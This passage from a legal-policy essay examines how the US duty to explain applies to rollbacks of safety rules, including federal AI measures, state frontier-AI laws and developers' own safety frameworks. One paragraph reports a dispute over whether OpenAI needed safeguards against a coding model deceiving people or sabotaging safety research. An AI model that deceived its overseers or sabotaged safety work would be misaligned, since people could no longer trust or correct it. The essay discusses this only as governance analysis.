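No published count for 2025 and 2026 seems to match Davis Noll's. The available figures mix rules with canceled grants, dismissed staff, deportations and much else:

- Bayles (2026), in *In First Year, Trump Lost Most Cases But Often Won Appeals*, reviewed more than 400 lawsuits and found that the administration lost nearly twice as often as it won, though it did better on appeal.
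- The advocacy group Court Accountability found that it won 41% of cases in district courts, 45% in appeals courts and 84% in the Supreme Court, according to Above the Law's *How Trump's True Believer Judges Are Warping the Federal Courts* (2026).
- Just Security's *The "Presumption of Regularity" in Trump Administration Litigation* (2025) listed 68 cases by November 20, 2025, in which courts found that the government had acted arbitrarily and capriciously. Few of them concerned safety rules.

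The Supreme Court figure includes many emergency orders, which apply while a case continues and may not decide who is right. The administration's defenders also cite such orders. Fox News reports that Chad Mizelle, a former Justice Department official, counted 133 district court rulings against the administration in 2025 that higher courts had suspended or overturned. Inside Climate News' *Trump 2.0 Environmental Case Scorecard* also counts temporary rulings, so its tally can change as cases proceed.

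The share of rollbacks that these lawsuits represent is also hard to estimate. The White House office that reviews regulations reported 129 deregulatory actions for every new regulation in the first eight months of the term. But experts with differing politics told Government Executive (2026) that the administration had overstated its success at cutting regulations.

Some agencies may have accepted a higher risk of losing in court. Legal Planet's *Environmental Rollbacks* (2025) argues that the president pushed them to make bold legal arguments when safer ones were available. The endangerment finding is the clearest example, because a win on the EPA's legal theory would bind later administrations. A low win rate could then partly reflect deliberate risk-taking.

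Individual rulings on health and environmental protection in 2026 went both ways:

- **Soot.** When the D.C. Circuit refused in June to cancel the EPA's 2024 limits, it rejected arguments that the agency had lacked power to issue them and that concern for environmental justice had tainted its decision, according to King (2026), in *DC Circuit rebuffs Trump bid to revoke Biden soot rule*. The annual limit stayed at 9 micrograms per cubic meter of air.
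- **Pollution reviews.** In July the same court upheld the EPA's test for when a plant needs a new pollution review, a policy from the first Trump term that it found lawful and adequately reasoned. Guillén (2026), in *DC Circuit upholds Pruitt-era EPA air permitting policy*, notes that opponents can still bring suits over individual cases.
- **Wetlands.** In March the D.C. Circuit ruled that the EPA's 2020 approval of Florida's program for wetlands permits violated the Endangered Species Act, which Jones (2026), in *Environmental Rollback Litigation Wins in Court*, describes as reversing a rollback of federal oversight.

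Neither of the government's two defeats on this list resulted from a thin explanation for withdrawing a rule. In the soot case, the EPA had asked the court to strike down the rule instead of withdrawing it. A pending case over the EPA's extension of methane deadlines for oil and gas companies is a closer test of the explanation duty. At a hearing in October 2026, D.C. Circuit judges seemed unsure that the agency had acted properly, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Not Fan Of EPA's Citation Habits In Methane Appeal*.

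### How often agencies change their reading of a statute

Losses in court are a poor measure of how often agencies reverse themselves. In *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court thought they did so too freely because *Chevron* let an agency "change positions as much as it likes" whenever a statute was ambiguous. Justice Gorsuch described the result as whiplash.

Bressman and Stack (2025), in *Regulatory Settlement, Stare Decisis, and Loper Bright*, tested this claim. They found 96 decisions between 2004 and 2024 in which the D.C. Circuit called a statute ambiguous and accepted the reading an agency had adopted through notice and comment. These agencies had a court's assurance that they could choose a different reading. The authors then traced what happened to each regulation and found only three reversals:

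- The Federal Communications Commission changed its mind about whether broadband is a telecommunications service, which determines whether it can require internet providers to treat all traffic equally.
- The Labor Department changed its view of which union bodies have to file financial reports.
- The Education Department dropped its test of whether career programs prepare students for "gainful employment", and later restored it.

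Bressman and Stack counted a reversal only when an agency's new legal reading was wholly inconsistent with its old one. Gray wolves lost federal protection in some states, then in most of the country, and later got most of it back, but they did not count these changes because the wildlife agency never changed its view of its own legal powers.

The airbag rescission would not have counted either, since NHTSA withdrew the requirement without claiming that the vehicle safety act had changed its meaning. The study also covers only regulations that had already survived review in one court. It is good evidence against the Supreme Court's view that agencies constantly reinterpret their statutes, but it doesn't show that agencies rarely withdraw safeguards for reasons of cost or policy.

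Agencies revise their rules often. Bressman and Stack cite a study by Wendy Wagner and others that followed about 180 rules over several decades and found 462 revisions. Two-thirds of these used procedures meant for small corrections, and the rest went through notice and comment.

### The case for lighter review

Critics object that strict review gives judges too much control over decisions that belong to elected governments. Cristina Rodríguez's worry about frustrating voters is one version of this objection. Nicholas Bagley, a law professor at the University of Michigan, argued in *The Procedure Fetish* (2019) that people who want an active government should be more suspicious of procedural demands, which often stop agencies from doing useful work.

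Bolinder (2026), in *Dodging Chevron's Redux*, argues that Congress took the words "arbitrary" and "capricious" from earlier cases in which courts had reviewed agencies very lightly. In one of them, from 1936, telephone companies challenged federal accounting rules. Justice Cardozo wrote that a court could not reject a rule for being unwise or burdensome, but only for being so unreasonable that it looked like "the expression of a whim rather than an exercise of judgment".

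Bolinder wants courts to decide first, and strictly, whether a statute allows what the agency did. If it does, he thinks they should uphold any decision that is reasonable and reasonably explained. He still wants courts to ask for reasons. Cardozo went through each of the companies' objections, and Bolinder accepts that a court may not invent a justification for an agency.

His test would probably not change the core of *State Farm*, because NHTSA gave no reason at all for rejecting an airbags-only rule. It would matter more in close cases, such as the dispute over detachable seatbelts.

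Davis Noll's figures suggest that lighter review of agencies' explanations could have changed the outcome in at most a little over a third of the first Trump administration's court defeats. About 63% of the defeats involved a violation of a statute or a lack of authority, which Bolinder would have courts review strictly. In some of the remaining cases, the agency had skipped public comment.

It is also unclear whether Bolinder's approach would make judges more predictable. When the dispute was about explanation, Republican appointees ruled for the government 49% of the time and Democratic appointees 18%. Judges were just as divided when it was about the meaning of a statute, the kind of question Bolinder wants them to examine closely, with figures of 52% and 19%.

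Defenders of stricter review see the duty as a check on careless change. William Buzbee's *The Tethered President* (2018) sets out the legal limits on sudden reversals, and Bressman and Stack describe it as an answer to the idea that agencies can change policy on a whim. Vester also defends close review because it moderates damaging reversals. Davis Noll's examples of agencies that ignored the benefits they were giving up support this view. Without the duty to explain, an agency could repeal a rule on smoke or soot without disclosing how many illnesses it expected to result.

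The defenders have the better case when the duty requires an agency to address facts it already has. The EPA needed no new data to withdraw the lead-paint opt-out, and the Department of Transportation won in 1986 after discussing the airbags-only rule it had previously ignored. The critics have a stronger case when courts demand more, for example by faulting an agency for not considering alternatives that nobody had raised. Judges also differ widely, so it is hard to know how much explanation will be enough.

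### Whether review slows rulemaking

Lawyers use the word "ossification" for the idea that agencies have become slow and timid because they must explain so much. Making a rule can take a long time. Davis Noll cites research that found an average of 42 months at the Food and Drug Administration. But courts are only one cause of delay. Presidents and Congress have added their own requirements for economic and other analysis, and an agency may be slow because it has too few staff or faces a hard problem.

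Bressman and Stack report that the number of rules has stayed fairly constant for several decades, even as the requirements grew. This counts against the strongest version of the complaint, that the requirements keep agencies from issuing rules. However, some of the evidence comes from the number of pages in the Federal Register, which is a poor measure here because an agency that spends ten more pages defending its decision adds to the total without regulating anything more.

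The total number of rules could also hold steady while agencies issue more easy rules and avoid difficult ones, or spend years gathering evidence for a rule they could have issued sooner. Nobody can easily count the rules that officials never proposed. So the evidence does not show that review has stopped rulemaking, but it leaves open whether review delays or deters particular rules that would have saved lives.

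Slowness has some advantages. Bressman and Stack describe Aaron Nielson's argument that rules are more believable when they are hard to change. A company is more likely to buy expensive pollution filters if it expects the rule requiring them to last. Delay also keeps people protected for longer when an agency is withdrawing a sound safety rule, though it leaves them exposed when the agency is adopting one.

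### Tightening a rule under the same duty

The same duty applies when an agency strengthens protection, as the broadcasting and overtime cases showed. Bloomberg Law noted that the Biden administration also lost some cases in its early months. Brookings calls administrative law a "common pool" because courts can cite a ruling against one agency in later cases against any other. Opponents of a future safety rule can therefore use the precedents that environmental groups won against Trump's rollbacks.

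In practice, an agency can face a heavier burden when it loosens a rule than when it regulates a danger for the first time. It usually has to explain why it is departing from its own earlier finding that the rule was worthwhile, while a first regulation may have no earlier finding to contradict.

Timing also favors rules that have taken effect. Brookings points out that companies become less interested in repeal once they have paid to comply, particularly if the cost keeps out new competitors. An administration that wants to loosen a recent rule therefore has reason to hurry, and it may try to postpone the rule without the explanation and public comment that courts require. An administration that wants a stricter rule can usually leave the existing rule in force while it prepares the new one.

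An agency that never adopts a safeguard has little to explain, so the duty helps people defending an existing safeguard more than people still asking for one. Someone who wants a new safeguard to last should try to get it into force early, with a published estimate of the harm it prevents, so that a later administration has to answer that estimate before removing the safeguard.

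## Which government AI safeguards carry the duty

Courts have used the duty to explain against many rollbacks of environmental and immigration policy, but it applies to few federal AI measures. The second Trump administration has revoked or loosened five notable AI measures since January 2025, and only the rollback of the one on cars clearly had to come with reasons that a court could examine.

| Measure | What the government did | Could a court review the reasons? |
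|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 on AI safety (2023) | President Trump revoked it in January 2025. | No. The APA does not cover the President. |
| Memorandum M-24-10 on federal agencies' own use of AI (2024) | The White House budget office replaced it in April 2025. | Perhaps, but few people could sue. |
| AI Diffusion Rule on exports of chips and models (2025) | The Commerce Department stopped enforcing it in May 2025 and rescinded it in November 2026. | No. The export statute excludes APA review. |
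| Presumption against selling certain advanced chips to China | The Commerce Department replaced it with case-by-case review in January 2026. | No, for the same reason. |
| Crash reporting for automated vehicles (2021) | NHTSA narrowed it in June 2025. | Yes, if the challenger has standing. |

### Orders the President signs

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, was the broadest federal measure on AI safety. It used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute on industrial supply, to require companies training the largest models to report their plans and safety test results to the government. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, as the law firm Lewis Brisbois (2026) notes. The same document canceled 78 earlier orders and memoranda. It criticized diversity programs, border policy and climate rules, but gave no reason specific to AI.

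An agency that dropped a safety rule this way would almost certainly lose in court. Under *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992), the President does not have to meet the same standard. Massachusetts had lost a House seat after the 1990 census and blamed the way the Commerce Department had assigned federal employees overseas to their home states. The Supreme Court held that the final action was the President's report to Congress, and that the President is not an "agency" under the APA. The act's definition neither names nor excludes him, and given his constitutional position, the Court would not review his decisions for abuse of discretion unless Congress expressly told it to. People can still challenge a presidential order as unconstitutional.

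The exemption does not cover agencies carrying out the President's orders. Three days after the revocation, the President issued a second order directing agencies to identify actions they had taken under the revoked order and to suspend, revise or rescind any that conflicted with the new policy. An agency that had already issued a binding rule would generally have had to explain its repeal. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a binding rule requiring quarterly reports from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. It had not finalized the rule when Biden left office, so there was no binding rule to repeal.

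### Guidance on the government's own AI

In March 2024, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-24-10, which required federal agencies to test and monitor AI systems that could affect people's safety or rights, and to stop using systems that fell short. M-25-21 replaced it in April 2025, merging the safety and rights categories into one, "high-impact" AI, and giving agencies a year to comply. It kept several of the main safeguards, including testing before use and a written assessment of the system's likely effects.

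OMB did not need notice and comment to issue M-25-21, since the APA exempts guidance and internal management. But OMB is an agency, and courts can review its memoranda. In early 2025 a federal judge in Washington blocked one that froze federal grants, partly because OMB had probably acted arbitrarily. Grant recipients stood to lose money under that memorandum. M-25-21 tells officials how to manage software, so it is much harder to find someone the memorandum itself harms. A person who lost a benefit because of a badly tested system would more naturally challenge the decision to end the benefit than the memorandum. Courts have also not settled whether the change-in-position doctrine covers such guidance.

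Even a successful challenge would have had little effect on frontier AI, because both memoranda govern how agencies use AI and impose no direct duties on the companies that develop it.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The export rules came closer to regulating frontier models. In January 2025, a week before Biden left office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. It required licenses to export advanced chips to most of the world. It also created the first export control on model weights, the numerical parameters that determine how a model behaves, and applied it to the most advanced models. Most companies had to comply by May 15.

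Two days before that deadline, BIS said in a press release that it would not enforce the rule, which it called "ill-conceived and counterproductive". In the web version, BIS said it had "announced" a rescission, while in the PDF it said it had "initiated" one. The difference matters because a rule stays in force until an agency formally removes it.

Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, whether the press release was itself a rule. The Congressional Review Act requires agencies to send new rules to Congress before they take effect and lets Congress vote them down through a fast procedure. In *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), GAO found that the rescission was only a plan, since the Commerce Department conceded that it had not taken the necessary steps and that the rule was still in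 the Code of Federal Regulations. But the refusal to enforce the rule was final, applied to everyone, and suspended the rule's licensing and reporting duties, so GAO concluded that the department should have submitted that refusal to Congress.

The Commerce Department had argued that it was only telling the public how it would use its enforcement discretion. GAO contrasted this with a 2018 Justice Department memorandum on prosecuting people who crossed the border illegally, which changed the government's priorities but left the law unchanged. The Commerce Department, however, was treating a whole rule as though it no longer existed. It had also told GAO that non-enforcement would have a "significant positive impact" on the market, which undercut its claim that this was an internal matter.

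GAO's reasoning would help anyone arguing that blanket non-enforcement is a decision an agency must defend. But GAO said the department had cited the wrong test, because the courts' test for final action doesn't determine what an agency must submit to Congress. Its opinion therefore does not settle whether a court could hear a challenge. Most courts also read the Congressional Review Act as barring lawsuits over an agency's failure to submit a rule.

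Meanwhile, companies had to work out which controls still applied. The Diffusion Rule had moved a 2023 license requirement to another part of the regulations, and exporters asked whether it had lapsed with the rest of the rule. BIS had to clarify that the requirement still covered advanced chips going to companies headquartered in China and other countries under a US arms embargo (Holland & Knight, 2026). BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March (Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule*, 2026). BIS had published a plan to use that rule to rescind parts of the Diffusion Rule.

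The formal rescission came on November 19, 2026, eighteen months after the press release, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). This interim final rule mostly tightens controls. It restricts overseas data centers that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies and requires licenses for advanced chips going to five countries where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. It took effect on publication, with a 60-day comment period afterwards. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the interim rule removed most of the Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights, but kept a few provisions, such as a license exception for chip manufacturing.

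### Why no court will review the rescission

In the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, Congress exempted functions under the act's export control part from the APA's sections on rulemaking and judicial review, with two narrow exceptions (U.S. Code, *Administrative procedure*, 2024). BIS therefore did not need to take comments before rescinding the Diffusion Rule, and nobody can ask a court to set the rescission aside as arbitrary and capricious.

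A company can still argue that BIS plainly exceeded its powers, but such claims rarely succeed. A Chinese textile maker made this argument after the Commerce Department put it on a trade blacklist over alleged forced labor, and the D.C. Circuit found in 2022 that the company was unlikely to win.

The exemption also covered the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Under this January rule, the bureau began to review license applications to sell Nvidia's H200 chip and its equivalents to China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them.

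By law, the President must notify one committee in each house of Congress before changing the export regulations and explain the "intent and rationale" of the change. The public may never see this explanation. If Congress finds the explanation weak, it can hold hearings or pass a law, but it cannot send the decision back for better reasons as a court can.

If the APA had applied, the May 2025 press release would have been a poor defense, because calling a policy ill-conceived doesn't answer the findings behind it. Morrison Foerster mentions protests from industry and US allies about the rule's effects, and these may have been a good reason to drop worldwide licensing for chips. But under *State Farm*, a court would have wanted a separate reason for dropping the control on model weights, as the Supreme Court did for airbags.

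In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security said the November rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. Ordinarily, challengers would ask whether the agency that signed the rule had exercised the judgment Congress gave it, but the exemption makes that argument useless here.

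### Crash reports from automated vehicles

NHTSA, the agency that lost the airbag case, has no such exemption. In 2021 it ordered manufacturers and operators to report crashes involving automated driving systems, which do all the driving at least in some conditions, and Level 2 driver assistance, which can steer and brake at the same time but requires a person to pay attention throughout. NHTSA explains that it had previously received few timely crash notifications, and that these were inconsistent across manufacturers.

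NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), now in force, gives companies five days to report the most serious crashes, up from one. These include crashes in which someone dies or goes to a hospital, an airbag inflates, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian or cyclist. A crash that leaves a vehicle needing a tow now counts as serious only if an automated driving system was involved, so companies no longer have to report a crash involving only Level 2 assistance if it meets none of the other criteria. Companies must report less serious crashes involving automated driving systems monthly, generally if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000.

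In a sentence near the beginning of the order, NHTSA draws on experience with earlier versions to say that the changes "maintain the safety benefits of reporting while reducing unnecessary burdens". Its chief counsel, Peter Simshauser, was more forthcoming in a statement quoted in FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025). He said the agency wanted manufacturers to develop their vehicles faster and spend less time on unnecessary process, and that it wanted to make America more welcoming to the technology. A court would look first for the agency's reasons in the order itself.

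The order is almost certainly final action, since a company that ignores it risks civil penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day. Under the Supreme Court's four main cases, the order is easier to defend than the airbag rescission, though it has one weak point.

NHTSA admitted that it was changing the requirements, as *Fox* requires. It trimmed the program but kept it, and still described timely crash information as necessary, so it did not contradict its original case for reporting. Researchers use the published reports, but reliance under *Encino* and *Regents* would be hard to prove because NHTSA had amended the order twice before and the current version runs for only three years.

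The weak point is the claim that the safety benefits remain the same. This is a factual claim, like the Forest Service's description of the risk to the Tongass as "minor". To support it, NHTSA would need to show how many Level 2 crashes it had learned of only because a vehicle was towed, and whether any of those reports had helped it find a defect. NHTSA also had an obvious alternative within its existing policy. It already accepted monthly reports of lesser crashes involving automated driving systems, and it could have moved Level 2 tow-aways to the same schedule. A court would probably uphold the longer deadline but might send the Level 2 change back to the agency. NHTSA could have reduced that risk by writing that it would lose some useful reports but thought the reduction in paperwork justified the loss.

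Someone would still have to sue, and carmakers have little reason to challenge lighter reporting. A safety group could argue that it had lost information, but courts are most receptive to that argument when a statute entitles the group to the information, and NHTSA publishes these reports largely by choice. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* (2026) takes the more practical route of asking for improvements when NHTSA seeks to extend the program. The group supports the extension but objects to letting companies keep their crash narratives confidential.

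### Federal duties on frontier models in December 2026

No current federal statute or rule appears to require a frontier developer to test a model for dangerous capabilities or to get permission before releasing it. General laws, such as those against fraud, still apply to these companies, and the remaining export controls restrict where advanced chips can go. With the control on model weights gone, the rest of the federal approach to frontier models is voluntary.

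President Trump set out that approach in an executive order of June 2, 2026. The order creates no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, as quoted in Built In's *Trump’s AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*. Developers may choose to give the government access to a powerful model up to 30 days before release, so that officials can look for security risks. These reviews may build on work by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), CAISI has voluntary agreements with major developers to evaluate models before release, mainly for risks involving cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

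CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the White House finished a framework for testing frontier models in August but had not released it by September. At the end of September, technology executives signed a separate accord with the administration. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president presented the accord as a sign that the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them.

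The duty to explain gives voluntary testing agreements and unpublished frameworks very little protection. If CAISI stopped testing models, the APA would apply in principle because an agency would be changing its policy. But a voluntary agreement gives outsiders no rights, and ending one imposes no obligations, so a court would probably find no final action to review, as in the *Centro* case on taxpayers' addresses. An unpublished framework has even less protection, because a challenger could not prove what the old policy was.

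Congress may change this. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) describes a bipartisan House draft that would write existing federal AI programs into law and override state AI laws for three years. If it passed, an agency could no longer end those programs on its own. After the November elections, WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) advised clients to expect more congressional oversight and to think carefully before making voluntary commitments. That advice makes sense for a company, but it shows the limits of a policy that relies on voluntary commitments.

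### State agencies

The main binding duties on frontier developers in the United States come from states. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. The federal APA does not apply to state agencies, but each of the three states has its own administrative procedure law with broadly similar requirements for giving reasons.

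- California requires a written statement of reasons when an agency proposes to adopt, amend or repeal a regulation, including the alternatives it considered. A state office checks that the change is necessary and clear, and any interested person can ask a court to rule on "any regulation or order of repeal".
- New York's definition of a rule includes its suspension or repeal. Its courts can overturn arbitrary and capricious decisions, and since 1985 its highest court has required an agency that departs from its own precedent to explain why.
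- In 1988 the Illinois Supreme Court adopted *State Farm*'s list of failures as its own test for arbitrary agency action.

These laws protect less than they might seem to, because the legislatures wrote the central requirements, such as publishing a safety framework, into statute. State agencies cannot repeal those requirements, so they will never have to explain a repeal. The duty to explain would apply to the details that agencies control. For example, SB 53 allows California's Office of Emergency Services to adopt regulations that accept compliance with a suitable federal standard in place of the state's incident reporting. If the office accepted a weaker standard, it would normally have to give reasons that a court could review. A state attorney general who brings no cases is as hard to challenge as a federal agency that brings none.

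### When a legislature changes its mind

A legislature can loosen its own safeguards with much less explanation. In 2026 the European Union passed an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, that postponed the AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems. Rules for uses such as hiring moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and rules for AI built into regulated products moved to August 2028. The EU justified the delay largely by saying that the technical standards companies needed were not ready.

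The EU treaties require every legal act, including legislation, to state the reasons on which it is based. But for general legislation the Court of Justice accepts a broad account of the situation and the aims. It would not require lawmakers to explain why they had not delayed only the duties that depended on missing standards, though an American court would require that of an agency. Congress has even more freedom. In a 1993 case about cable television, the Supreme Court said that it never requires a legislature to give its reasons for enacting a statute.

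Letting legislators repeal a safeguard without addressing the evidence for it is defensible, since voters can remove them and a majority in two chambers is hard to assemble. But supporters of a safeguard must then choose where to put it. A duty in a statute survives a change of administration, though a new majority can repeal it without giving reasons. Any new president can try to reverse a duty in an agency's rule, but the agency must explain the change. The usual compromise is to put the basic duty in the statute and let an agency set the technical details, which will need updating.

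### Put "revoking" beside "establishing"

In *State Farm*, it helped the insurers that the vehicle safety act put "revoking" a standard beside "establishing" one. A future AI statute could use the same words, but they would have missed several of the ways in which federal AI safeguards have weakened since 2025. A fuller clause might read:

> Sections 553 and 701 to 706 of title 5 apply to any order establishing, amending, suspending, postponing or revoking a safeguard under this Act, to any decision to let a safeguard expire, and to any general policy of not enforcing one.

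The last part responds to the Diffusion Rule. Under *Heckler v. Chaney*, Congress can make non-enforcement reviewable by giving the agency guidelines to follow, so the statute should also specify when the agency may decline to enforce. The expiry wording responds to NHTSA's crash reporting order, which will lapse in 2028 if the agency does nothing. Unless the statute requires a decision by a set date, nobody will have to explain the lapse.

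Congress should give the power to loosen a safeguard to the head of an agency. If it lets the President grant exemptions, as the Clean Air Act did for the coke ovens, then under *Franklin* it must expressly authorize courts to review them for abuse of discretion.

Drafters will face pressure to copy the export statute's exemption because evidence about AI and weapons may be too dangerous to publish. A narrower model is the rule for designating foreign terrorist organizations, which lets the State Department rely on classified material that it shows to the judges privately. An AI statute could allow the same and also require a public summary.

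The statute could also require the agency to publish the harm it expects each safeguard to prevent, so that a later administration would have to address that finding if it loosened the safeguard. If the public had a right to see test results and incident reports, the agency's claims would be easier to check, and researchers might have standing to sue if the agency stopped collecting them.

Congress has sometimes gone further and forbidden an agency to weaken its own rules, as it did with energy efficiency standards for appliances. A similar ban would be risky for AI, where a test can become useless within months. A better approach would let the agency replace an outdated test immediately if it finds the new one at least as protective, and take public comments afterwards. Any change that lowers protection would have to wait until the agency had taken and answered comments on it.

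## When a developer loosens its own safeguards

Companies control most of the safeguards on frontier models, and the APA does not bind them. A developer can drop a test, or open a restricted model to everyone, without considering narrower changes or how people relied on the old safeguard. Nobody can ask a court to cancel the decision as arbitrary. But California requires the largest developers to publish a justification when they materially change their safety frameworks, the policies that set out what safeguards their models need. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and companies that signed the EU's code of practice have promised to explain their changes to a regulator.

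### California's 30 days

*SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (California Legislature, 2025) places its main duties on companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a weapon that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company tests for dangerous capabilities and responds to the results.

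The Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains that the law does not specify which standards or methods a framework must contain. Once a company publishes its framework, however, it must follow that framework, so it can drop an inconvenient commitment only by changing the framework openly. If the change is a "material modification", the company must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

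This clause gives companies considerable leeway. A developer could apparently weaken a safeguard first and explain it up to a month later, whereas an agency has to give its reasons in the decision itself. The act does not define "material", say what a justification must contain, or require the company to keep the old version online, so readers may need their own copy to see what was removed. The clause covers only changes to the framework. When a developer releases a new or substantially modified model, it must list any general restrictions on its use. If it later lifts one of those restrictions on the same model, it does not have to justify the change unless the framework changes too.

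The company publishes its justification on its website, and no official has to approve it. Only the Attorney General can sue for a penalty, which cannot exceed $1 million per violation. For the smallest company covered, that is 0.2% of annual revenue. The Attorney General could probably sue a developer that published no justification, because the penalty applies to anyone who fails to publish a "compliant document". A weak justification would be harder to challenge. If a company wrote only that it had updated its framework to reflect recent experience, the Attorney General would have to persuade a court that this was no justification or that it was materially misleading. The act protects statements that were made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances.

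The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to check whether companies keep their commitments. The group expects enforcement to depend on the press, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. An earlier draft would have required annual outside audits from 2030, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, but the legislature dropped the requirement.

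*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, defends the law's general approach. It argues that companies have much of the technical expertise, and that legislators who write detailed rules too early may lock in ineffective ones. Requiring companies to disclose their practices and evidence gives governments something to check and helps them write better rules later. The report accepts that California still has to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and assess companies' claims. Until it does, a published justification will be useful mainly to outsiders who already know enough to question it.

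### New York and Illinois

The final text of New York's RAISE Act, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats California's justification clause almost word for word. It requires somewhat more of the framework itself, which must describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each subject, while California requires only a description of how the company "approaches" it. A second violation can cost up to $3 million. The act does not require audits.

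New York also gives rulemaking power to a new office in its Department of Financial Services, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes. The office may add publication requirements that promote safety and transparency. It could require a developer to list every commitment it has removed and to address the risk assessment behind each one. That would bring the one-line duty closer to what *Fox* requires of an agency.

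Illinois's SB 315 will add an independent check. Most of the act takes effect at the beginning of 2027, but the framework and audit duties start on January 1, 2028, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* confirms that the signed law includes the 30-day justification.

The Illinois General Assembly's engrossed *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor may see unredacted documents and cannot have a financial interest in the developer. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report. The justification is one of the requirements the auditor checks, so the auditor should catch a developer that loosened its framework without giving a justification.

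The bill does not require the auditor to judge whether the justification is convincing. Still, an auditor who reads internal documents might notice that the published reason was not the real one, as happened in the census case when the government had to hand over its files.

### The European code

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet the AI Act's binding duties for the most capable models. Signatories promise to attach a changelog to every update of their framework, with a version number, the date, and an explanation of how and why they changed it. They must give the European Commission's AI Office the full text within five business days of confirming the update, but the public may get only a summary. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that disclosures about models also go to regulators in the EU,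 whereas California's go on a website.

When a developer gives a weak explanation, an expert regulator can do more about it than a visitor to the developer's website can. The AI Office can demand further information, and the Commission can order the developer to reduce a serious risk or restrict a model. Since August 2026 the Commission can also impose fines, but it would have to show that the developer had breached the AI Act, and a poor changelog would not normally be enough.

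| Law or code | Who reads the justification | Can anyone reject a weak one? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | The public | No express power, but the Attorney General can sue if it is missing or misleading | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The public | As in California, but a state office can add requirements | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
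| Illinois's SB 315, framework duties from January 2028 | The public and an outside auditor | As in California, though the auditor can report that the company did not comply | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| EU Code of Practice, with the AI Act | The AI Office, and sometimes the public in summary | The Commission can ask for more and order measures under the AI Act | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

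### A change or a clarification?

All these duties apply only if there has been a change, which a company may deny. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that reached the "high risk" threshold for cybersecurity in the company's safety framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that the framework therefore required special safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, though it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous", according to Fortune (2026). It pointed to its safety report on the model, which said the safeguards were necessary only if the cyber risk came with long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone on long tasks.

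OpenAI had nothing to justify if its reading is right, but if the Midas Project is right, OpenAI either broke its own framework or changed it without saying so. The e-cigarette companies lost a similar argument in *Wages and White Lion* because the FDA had never made a firm commitment, and a company that writes vague safeguards gets the same advantage the FDA had. OpenAI could have avoided much of the dispute by adding the extra condition to the framework, with a date and a reason, before releasing the model. SB 53 may not have required that, because the act has no provision on whether reinterpreting existing text counts as a modification.

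### OpenAI's conditions for lowering safeguards

OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The new version allows it to lower its requirements if another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the adjustment publicly and keep its protections stronger than the other developer's.

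OpenAI reasons that its safeguards prevent less harm once people can get the same capability elsewhere. That makes sense for a determined attacker who can switch models easily. It is less convincing if the other model is expensive or hard to run, or if many people misuse whichever model they already have. Critics worry about a race to the bottom, in which each developer justifies weaker safeguards by citing a slightly more careless competitor. OpenAI's last condition is meant to prevent this, but a company can weaken its safeguards a lot and still have better ones than a competitor with none.

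The conditions would satisfy some of what courts ask of agencies. OpenAI would have to admit the change and reassess the danger that led it to adopt the safeguard. It would not have to look for the smallest reduction that would meet its purpose, or consider people who had relied on the safeguard, such as a school that dropped its own content filter because the model refused certain requests.

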